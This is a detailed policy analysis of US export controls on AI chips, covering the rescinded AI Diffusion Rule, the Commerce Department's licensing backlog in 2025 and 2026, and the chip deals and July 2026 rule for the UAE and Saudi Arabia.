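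The association's strongest point about data was that chips could have been counted more than once, because a chip may cross several borders during manufacture and each country's total could have included it. In the association's example, chips with an actual capacity of 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to the countries' combined totals. BIS had partly dealt with this through an exception for manufacturing, under which shipments did not count towards the allocations. But factories under government control could not use the exception, and it did not cover repair or refurbishment. The association also pointed out that some factories would not know a chip's TPP, because a separate rule barred them from relying on specifications from designers that BIS had not approved.

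It also expected the 26.9 million limit to become outdated quickly. The TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years, and those members expected it to double or triple again. A fixed limit would then have covered fewer and fewer chips. BIS would probably have replied that it intended this, because a buyer of faster chips gets more computing power from each one. That reply only partly answers the objection, because the largest training clusters were growing too, and a purchase that looked significant in 2025 might be trivial by 2027. BIS planned to review the allocations every year but did not commit to doing the same for the exception.

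Another complaint was that the exception gave "ultimate consignee" a different meaning from the rest of the EAR, which was bound to confuse compliance staff. But BIS had a reason to apply the limit to the parent company, since a limit on each recipient would have let a corporate group multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

More broadly, the association warned that middle-group countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. It cited Alibaba's expansion abroad and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt as signs that alternatives were becoming available. These examples show that Chinese companies were competing for customers, but not that they could have supplied as many chips as the rule would have blocked.

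### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* that its head, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It argued that the new requirements would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised to formalize the rescission with a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS gave no timetable for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

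Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the earlier licence requirements still applied. Under those requirements, a Polish buyer would have needed no licence. A Saudi buyer without a Chinese parent would have had a presumption of approval, but there was no published figure for how large an order would attract closer review.

The legal position was less clear, because the text of the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the EAR. An exporter that ignored it was relying on a press release. At a meeting of a BIS advisory committee in June, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, called the situation "really scary" and urged BIS to "either fix it or don't". According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), she said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. For a supplier to the Polish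 company, that would have meant tracking the 26.9 million limit and applying for licences that BIS no longer intended to require.

The announcement was also legally questionable. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under that act. GAO reasoned that the order was a substantive change because it effectively suspended licensing and reporting requirements for a whole industry. In reporting the decision, Pillsbury suggested that exporters continue to check their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule to manage risk. The rule remained legally in effect until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

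## The licensing backlog of 2025 and 2026

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, large orders for the Gulf again depended on individual licences, and the office that issues them was already falling behind. BIS reported an average review time of 62 days for 2025, but more than half of the exporters who answered a survey in early 2026 reported an average of over 180 days. Both figures can be right because BIS averaged every kind of application it had finished, whereas the survey mostly reached chip companies, many of them selling to China. Nobody seems to have published an average for AI chips alone or for large orders of them.

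### BIS's own figures

In fiscal year 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It denied 2% of them, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a republished Reuters article. It approved 85%, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation republished in TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS presumably returned the other 13% without action, and any that were refiled will count in the statistics as two shorter cases.

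The next official figures came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. BIS reported an average processing time of 60 days for calendar year 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications. It called the 2025 pace expeditious because the average was well within the 90 days that the EAR allow and close to the previous year's, despite a 43-day government shutdown that slowed reviews.

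The official average had already risen from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, when Biden was still president. Critics of the Trump administration usually compare the 2023 figure with the later average of 62 days, which is only two days above the 2024 figure. Comparisons with 2023 are a little rough, because that figure covers a fiscal year and the others cover calendar years. The 2024 figure also comes from a report written under the new leadership, and in July 2026 a senator was still asking BIS for the separate 2024 report that the law requires. If the 2024 figure is roughly right, though, events in 2025 can't explain most of the rise. Officials slowed large Gulf orders in 2024, but those were probably too few to move an average over tens of thousands of applications.

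The averages cover everything BIS licenses, from firearms to fracking equipment to supercomputers. BIS did not break them down by product, destination or order size, and did not give a median.

The Semiconductor Industry Association collected narrower figures from its members, which include Intel and AMD. Its figures, reported by TTNews, show that licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. That is twice the 2023 average for all products, but only two weeks more than BIS's average for 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations objected that a chip going to an allied country needs a licence only if it could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. This omits AI chips for companies with a Chinese parent, which need a licence even if the buyer is in London. The objection is fair, though, because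 the association was measuring unusual cases. Most chips sold to Japan need no licence, and those that do tend to involve something officials want to examine.

### Applications that are still waiting

BIS calculated its average from the applications it had processed, so it left out those still open. Suppose BIS receives ten applications on the same day, closes nine after 30 days, and still has the tenth open after 300. The average for completed applications is 30 days. If BIS counted the tenth at its age so far, the average would be (9 × 30 + 300) ÷ 10, or 57 days, and would rise each day the application stayed open.

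If BIS then decided the tenth application, the official average would jump from 30 days to 57, even though the queue had shrunk. Such an average can therefore stay low while a backlog grows and rise as officials clear it.

BIS has not published the number of applications waiting, but two claims in Bloomberg's investigation allow a rough estimate. Two people familiar with the data said that processed licences fell by about 25% in 2025, and the person familiar with BIS's operations said that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If BIS processed about as many applications as it received in 2024, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed about 30,500, so the queue would have grown by about 4,000 over the year. This estimate relies on anonymous sources and an untested assumption about 2024, but it is consistent with a Reuters report from August 2025, in which two sources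 said that thousands of applications were stalled. One US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades.

BIS's 62-day average could also include some very long reviews. If 600 of the 30,500 applications had taken 300 days each and the rest had averaged 57, the overall average would still have been about 62 days, so several hundred AI chip orders could have waited most of a year. BIS did not specify whether its average included the waiting time that the 90-day limit leaves out.

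### What exporters reported

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, surveyed American exporters between January and March 2026. Three trade associations for the chip and technology industries sent the questionnaire to their members, asking for one reply per company from the head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role. CSIS received 41 responses, but ten people stopped after the screening questions, leaving 31 substantive responses. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports results as percentages of those who answered each question.

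| What companies reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Average review of more than 180 days | 56% |
| Average review of 300 days or more | 33% |
| Average review within the 90-day limit | 22% |
| Longer reviews than a year earlier | 78% |
| More than $10 million of exports delayed | 76% of those who gave a value |
| Business or contracts lost because of delays | 54% |
| Damage to relationships with existing customers | 62% |
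| Licence delays now built into sales planning | 85% |

These percentages are based on very few companies. CSIS compared the review times of 20 companies that named China as a main market with those of seven that did not, so 27 companies probably answered the question about time. If so, the 56% represents 15 companies, and one different answer would have changed it by almost four percentage points.

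CSIS acknowledged that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The associations that distributed the survey want faster licensing, although they did not pay for or design the survey or review its results. About two thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry and 94% had more than 500 employees, so the results may not hold for smaller exporters or other products. CSIS could not check any of the answers. These problems make the 56% a poor estimate for exporters in general, but they cast less doubt on whether long delays were happening, because the respondents were mostly experienced compliance staff at large companies, and about 15 of them reported average waits of at least twice the legal limit.

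Another difference is that CSIS gave each company equal weight, while BIS gave each application equal weight. In the CSIS results, a company with five difficult applications therefore counted as much as one with a thousand routine ones. Routine applications will dominate the BIS average if they are the most numerous.

The companies that exported mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days, against 135 for the others. The 135-day median is still well over 90 days, but it comes from only seven companies. CSIS grouped companies by main market rather than by each shipment's destination, so it could not separate delays on exports to allies from delays on exports to countries of concern. The survey suggests that a long wait for AI chips would not be unusual for a data centre in Riyadh, but it cannot be used to predict the length of that wait.

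Some companies had exports worth $100 million, $160 million or $600 million awaiting licenses. One reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treated as an extreme outlier that might represent a whole product line. Of the companies surveyed, 35% gave no value. Most of those who knew about licensing in other countries said allied governments finished their reviews within 60 days. Several companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of their applications, which small exporters are less able to do.

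The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July 2026. Zheng described it in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* as a "flash survey" with 31 respondents, mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. Some questions received only 20 or 21 responses. Zheng did not explain how the council chose or recruited the respondents.

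The council asked about pending licences, which BIS's average leaves out. It found that 66% of companies had waited at least three months on a pending licence, and 31% had waited one to two years. More than half said that comparable applications used to take one to three months. These are shares of companies, not licences, so a company with one stuck application and 200 quick approvals could be among the 31%. A wait of more than three months also does not prove that BIS broke the 90-day rule, because the rule excludes some kinds of waiting.

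Zheng also reported that 73% of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of the delays, and 55% had lost sales to other foreign competitors. She did not say how many companies these figures covered, but the percentages fit a group of 11 or 22. Most companies said that their pending applications were for products that customers could also buy from non-American suppliers. The council therefore argued that the delays had no strategic benefit. That may be true of much industrial equipment, but the argument is hard to apply to the most advanced AI chips because the survey covered many industries and did not separate out those chips.

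The two surveys may not be independent evidence, because large technology companies often belong to several associations and some of the same compliance officers may have answered both.

### Why reviews slowed down

The earliest explanation is that BIS put applications on hold in February 2025, shortly after the Trump administration took office. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), BIS hoped to return slowly to normal as political appointees took up their posts. Bloomberg, relying on one person and photographs of an officer's written procedures, reported that officials had told licensing officers to suspend all processing and that the order was still in effect in March. Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025) reported that BIS had paused and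 resumed processing several times by mid-August.

The pause is better documented than most of the other explanations, although its length is uncertain. It would have delayed every application in the queue and left officers with a larger backlog when they resumed work. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that, according to the agency's statistics, the number of licences issued had not changed. They said some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with BIS's operations called this account of the meeting false.

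The 43-day shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 slowed reviews. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* describes a period, apparently during the shutdown, when BIS gave priority to applications urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property. But exporters had been complaining of delays since February, so the shutdown worsened a backlog that already existed. Some of the applications it delayed will have closed in 2026, and their extra waiting time won't be reflected in BIS's published averages until the agency releases one for that year.

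#### Staff losses

BIS's headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026, according to federal personnel office figures reported by Bloomberg. Bloomberg also checked LinkedIn profiles and BIS's website, and found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, the arm that handles licences, had left. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025.

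BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, a drop close to the share of staff it lost. Understaffing is a plausible cause, but the shutdown and the fall in applications would also have lowered the number, and the published data don't show how much each contributed. The loss of specialists may have affected AI chip licensing more than the overall fall in headcount did. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that too few BIS staff understood semiconductors and that applications sat for a long time before BIS assigned an officer to them.

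The person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Even if that was true, someone still had to do their work. BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026, but it planned to spend most of its new money on enforcement.

BIS also had little basis for estimating how many staff it needed. GAO reported in June 2025 that the number of applications BIS processed each year rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while staffing in Export Administration barely changed. Applications per post rose from about 114 to about 174. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of that plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. BIS officials said that volatile budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. In March 2024 BIS produced what it called a workload assessment,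 but it did not give GAO the model behind its staffing numbers. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

GAO also found a cause of delay that more staff would not fix. The reviewing departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about a foreign buyer, because BIS kept its files in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials at those departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. An application could therefore go to higher committees even when no department opposed it. GAO did not count how often this happened. Its data end in 2024, so they cover the weaknesses BIS had going into 2025 but not the effect of the later staff departures.

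#### Review by senior officials

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors rarely took part in individual cases, and the regulations give the under secretary no defined role in them except on appeal. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so spending even two minutes on each would take more than three hours a day. Kessler has a computer system that speeds up the checks and lets him block any licence. The sources also said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, often wanted to make the final decision and had delayed some chip licences.

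The person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's involvement. The person accepted that the administration had taken more control of BIS's work, but said this had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. BIS's critics and defenders broadly agree that senior officials are more involved, but disagree about whether this slows the queue.

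A company with a large order and access to Under Secretary Kessler may get an answer quickly, while a smaller exporter waits for a final signature. Several people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that when industry representatives complain about delays, Kessler tells companies to call him to have a licence approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that he had pressed staff to speed up approvals of the H200, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

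BIS defended its closer scrutiny of licence applications by pointing out that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, BIS's main export blacklist, whereas BIS had granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. In testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) also said that officials had previously rubber-stamped licences for sensitive technologies. The Entity List figures show that policy towards blacklisted companies changed, but they are weaker evidence that officials had been careless with other applicants, or that an unlisted data centre company in the Gulf should wait longer.

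BIS's annual report contains little evidence that reviewers spent the extra time investigating buyers abroad. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed only 54 pre-licence checks on buyers, compared with 1,786 checks after delivery. Those 54 checks can account for very little of the overall delay, though reviewers can also investigate buyers in other ways, including with intelligence reports.

#### Decisions about China

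Several respondents told CSIS that BIS appeared to be holding applications for China at the final stage while its leaders settled the policy. That would help explain the longer median for companies that export mainly to China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that applications to sell billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment had also stalled. Nvidia said in July that the government had assured it of licences for a chip designed for China, but two weeks later BIS had issued none.

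This kind of delay is hard to fit into the EAR timetable because the permitted exclusions from the 90 days do not cover time spent waiting for BIS's own leadership to decide on a policy. BIS might have good reasons not to approve a sale during trade negotiations, but it could tell the applicant that the case is on hold. CSIS recommended that BIS do so and give an estimated date, so that companies could plan.

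Policy on China cannot explain all of the delays, because companies that exported mainly to other countries also reported long waits. Reuters' sources said in August 2025 that BIS was still approving some licences, especially for allies, but a trade consultant described delays for radar, sonar and sensors going to Latin America. A Gulf order could be delayed because officials are holding it for a negotiation with the host government, or simply because the queue is long.

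BIS also replied that fewer companies were applying. A 15% fall in applications would reduce the number processed, but it should also have shortened the queue if BIS had kept the same capacity. The delays may have caused some of the fall. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some opportunities because licensing had become too unpredictable, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled products.

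### What Congress has asked for

On 29 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler to ask how many employees had left, why applications took 62 days on average, and whether BIS was refusing to process some of them (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked whether the two men were personally reviewing applications and whether the committees that resolve disputes between departments were still meeting regularly. She wrote that BIS's activities appeared to have "ground to a halt", which is hard to reconcile with the 30,500 applications it processed.

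Her most useful question was how many applications BIS received in 2025 and how many it processed, because the answer would largely settle whether the queue had grown. She set a deadline of 12 August, but neither official appears to have replied publicly. BIS does not seem to have published an average for any part of 2026 either.

The administration's budget request would do little to shorten the queue. Kessler asked Congress for 370 more posts in enforcement, which would more than double that unit, and 38 more in Export Administration. The 38 would be engineers and technical experts who support enforcement cases, partly by determining whether past exports needed a licence. BIS also has more to review because the rule it published in November 2026 requires licences for AI chips going to five more countries.

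Congress has already passed one law on licensing data, which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law*. It requires BIS to report every year on applications to supply companies that are in countries under a US arms embargo and on the Entity List or a similar list of military buyers. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that everything except the overall statistics is normally confidential. BIS must give each application's date and outcome, but Akin's list of required details does not include the date of the decision, so Congress might not be able to calculate the wait. The reports would not cover an order from an unlisted company in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates.

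In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several bills on licensing. It voted 44 to 0 for H.R. 8285, according to The Lobby News' *Protecting American Competition Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require BIS to consider the competitive market when it reviews certain applications. This requirement might persuade officials to approve products that foreign companies already sell, but it would also give the same staff another factor to assess. The committee backed H.R. 8284, on the administration of licences, by 43 to 1, and two senators introduced a companion bill in June, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

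The most detailed proposal on delays is H.R. 8289, the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced on 15 April 2026. Under the bill, BIS "should" decide each application within 90 days of submission. The word "should" makes this a target, and applicants would still not receive a licence by default if BIS missed it. If BIS had not decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why. GAO would audit the review process and publish its findings.

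The bill would also require quarterly reports to Congress with the average and median processing times. BIS would have to count calendar days from the first submission to the day it told the applicant its decision, including the waiting time that the 90-day rule leaves out. It would also have to report how many applications had been pending for at least 90 days and summarise the reasons. In the example of ten applications, Congress would see the 30-day average and learn that one case was still open, but not that it had been open for 300 days.

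The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8289 by 44 to 0 on 22 April, the last action listed in LegiScan's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Meeks offered the same text as an amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

Even if the bill passed, the reports would give AI chip exporters only part of the information they need. BIS would give average times by country and, separately, by classification number. An exporter could look up the average for the Emirates and the average for 3A090 chips, but not the average for 3A090 chips going to the Emirates. The bill does not require a breakdown by number of chips or aggregate TPP, so the reports would not show whether an order for 10,000 chips takes longer than an order for 100.

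## Chip licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2025 to 2026

Two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus on ten square miles and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The US and UAE governments also agreed a framework for cooperation on AI, and Saudi Arabia later reached its own agreement with the United States. In the 2024 slowdown, officials had held up large Gulf orders without defining "large". After May 2025, they negotiated volumes buyer by buyer. BIS tried to extend this approach to the rest of the world in a draft rule of March 2026.

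### The reported allowance for the Emirates

The best-known figure for the Emirates, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg and Reuters while the deal was still a draft. Reuters' two sources, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), said the arrangement would run from 2025 to at least 2027 and possibly to 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year. American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest for data centres they might build in the Emirates.

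BIS did not repeat the figure in its July 2026 rule on the Emirates or in the accompanying press release, so the allowance is better understood as a reported negotiating position than as a legal limit.

According to Bloomberg's sources in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), G42 would have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. If that meant 300,000 new chips over three years, each would count as between three and five H100s. At that rate, 500,000 chips would have an aggregate TPP of at least 26 billion. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated the Emirates 790 million over three years, although validated companies could have built more outside that allocation.

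### Volumes licensed and delivered

Microsoft was the first company to get licences from the second Trump administration to ship chips to the Emirates and, unusually, it published the figures. Under earlier licences, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, using a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. These were GB300s, the most advanced chips Nvidia then sold, each with the computing power of ten or more A100s, so the September approval probably covered only 4,000 to 6,000 actual chips.

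In October BIS issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips under the May agreement, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. BIS did not disclose the number of chips, and EnterpriseAM reported that none were for G42. It is unclear whether this batch included Microsoft's.

On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. This was about a third of G42's reported share for a single year. But if each chip is counted as three to five H100s, each approval came to roughly 1.8 to 2.8 billion TPP, at least twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain had announced earlier the same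 day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, of which the Commerce Department's approval covered less than 6%.

Much less information is available about deliveries. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). He did not say how many chips had arrived or name the recipient. Microsoft already had chips in the country, so he presumably meant the first batch under the November approval, which he had just mentioned.

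| Date | Announced or reported | Licensed | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s for Microsoft | Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under earlier licences |
| October 2025 | – | Several billion dollars' worth for the Emirates, number undisclosed | – |
| November 2025 | 600,000 chips for Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | – |
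| May 2026 | – | – | First batch in the Emirates, number undisclosed |
| July 2026 | – | No licence or volume limit for listed buyers in the Emirates | – |
| August 2026 | – | – | AMD systems running in Saudi Arabia, number undisclosed |
| October 2026 | About 27,000 Nvidia chips for Humain | – | – |

### What the governments bargained over

The Emirates offered investment in return for chips. In early 2025 they promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and under the May framework they also agreed to match their spending on AI data centres at home with spending on American ones. BIS issued the October licences after the Emirates had committed to what TechInformed called a "reciprocal investment amount". Neither government seems to have published a formula linking investment to chip numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the investment determined how many chips were licensed or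 only when.

The Gulf agreements added to the ordinary licence review a condition that only a government or a very large investor could meet. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy". It gave Washington influence over where Gulf money went, but it also meant a well-run data centre company could wait months for reasons unrelated to its own application.

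The governments also had to agree on security. At the launch of the campus, the Emirates agreed to prevent diversion and to work with the United States on checking customers. The computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. A month later, American officials had still not settled the security conditions for exporting the chips or how they would enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. A joint working group did not meet until April 2026. It was still discussing the export controls, investment screening and technology protection needed to allow chip exports, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

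The third issue was how to divide the chips between American and Emirati companies. BIS never published the reported 80/20 split, but it licensed American companies first. Microsoft called its approval a "first step" towards access for Emirati companies (Semafor, *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*). American operators are easier for the US government to supervise because they have headquarters, staff and assets within reach of American courts.

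Most details of the licences are confidential. The maximum volumes for G42 and Humain are public, as are Microsoft's volumes, which the company disclosed. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It also did not say when either company had applied, so outsiders cannot calculate how long BIS took to review these two very large orders.

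### The Stargate UAE campus

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners announced it on 22 May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts.

The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that the first stage's 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reported. That is about 1,400 GB300 servers, each holding 72 chips and using about 140 kilowatts. On the same basis, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use about 68 megawatts, a third of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate covers only the servers and a data centre also needs power for cooling. Still, the November approval was probably not enough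 to fill the first two buildings, unless the American partners had their own licences.

G42 waited almost exactly six months from the announcement to its approval. While the chip licences were pending, Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that structural work was under way and that some of the equipment with long delivery times had already arrived. When the approval came, the UAE Embassy said the campus "remains on schedule".

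The first chips had reached the Emirates by 8 May 2026, when the ambassador said that the first 200 megawatts would be online "very soon". *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, from the promotional site UAE Preferred, had given a target of the third quarter of 2026. By June the launch was expected before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). TradeArabia's *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus* (2026) reported that Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced on 8 December that it had finished constructing the two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* added that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the systems before regular use.

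There is little public evidence that licensing delayed the opening of the first stage. The buildings were finished seven months after the first chips arrived and more than a year after G42 got its approval. Licensing can explain at most the six months in 2025, when construction still had a long way to go. G42 might have ordered equipment or raised money faster with a licence in hand, or later batches of chips may have come slowly.

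The war with Iran is at least as plausible a cause of delay in 2026. In March Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters' sources said that by September planners were replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the schedule.

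### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced negotiated volumes with a list of approved buyers in the Emirates, in a Federal Register rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

BIS first removed the Emirates from country groups D:4 and D:3, the latter of which concerns chemical and biological weapons. It then added them to A:5, the group for the closest US partners. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, except for buyers whose parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau.

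But for the Emirates, BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips unless the ultimate consignee and every end user were on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. It did this by amending the regulation for the less powerful chips and, for the more powerful ones, by relying on the worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it was still declining to enforce against most other countries.

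| Buyer in the Emirates | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None stated |
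| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No | – |
| Everyone else | Licence needed | No | – |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Without this exclusion, many businesses could have claimed to be part of the government, because the state owns many of the country's large companies.

G42 and Core42 were the only Emirati companies on the original list, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS said the two companies would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then. It did not define the term, so it is unclear whether they need to register in the United States, move their headquarters there or change their owners. If their status lapses, their suppliers will have to apply for licences again.

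Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within five more days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can object to an ordinary licence, have no formal role in this decision. It also matters more than a licensing decision, because a place on the list covers all future orders instead of one. It is unclear whether BIS has added anyone since July.

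#### Volume and reporting

BIS set no volume limit for listed buyers, so G42 could buy 35,000 chips or 350,000, and the rule does not limit it to a fifth of the country's total. The investment commitments may still limit purchases in practice, since BIS announced at the same time that the Emirates had reaffirmed them.

The rule also contains few reporting duties. BIS noted that companies must keep records of shipments made under licences and licence exceptions, and that exports under the Strategic Trade Authorization still require filings in the government's export system. But listed buyers need neither a licence nor an exception to receive AI chips. BIS did not ask G42 for the six-monthly reports on its stock and customers that the data centre programme of October 2024 would have required. The conditions attached to the November 2025 approval may still apply to chips delivered under it,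 and the two governments may have agreed on other checks in private.

BIS estimated that the whole rule would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, out of the roughly 30,500 it processes. The biggest chip orders are few, so removing them from the queue barely shortens it for other exporters.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS justified the change mainly by the military relationship. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the Emirates' designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and their support for Operation Epic Fury. It also mentioned more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's own export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the rule as a reward for help in the war with Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI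 chips and military equipment*, wrote that American technology companies could also expect more sales.

These are reasons to trust the Emirati government, but they are less useful for deciding how many chips a particular company can safely receive. BIS offered no analysis of that question.

Critics of the rule worry about diversion, especially remote access. Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* their fear that G42 could buy unlimited chips and rent the computing power to China. The list does not address this concern, because it controls who receives the hardware, and in July the EAR did not yet cover remote rentals.

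BIS replied that it has an export control officer in the Emirates and works with the local authorities against smuggling networks. It added that being on the list does not remove the EAR's separate restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits directly from the rule, so his assurance alone carries limited weight. BIS answered the criticism better in November, when it added large-scale rentals to Chinese companies to the uses that require a licence.

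Senator Warren objected to the treatment of MGX, which had used USD1, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

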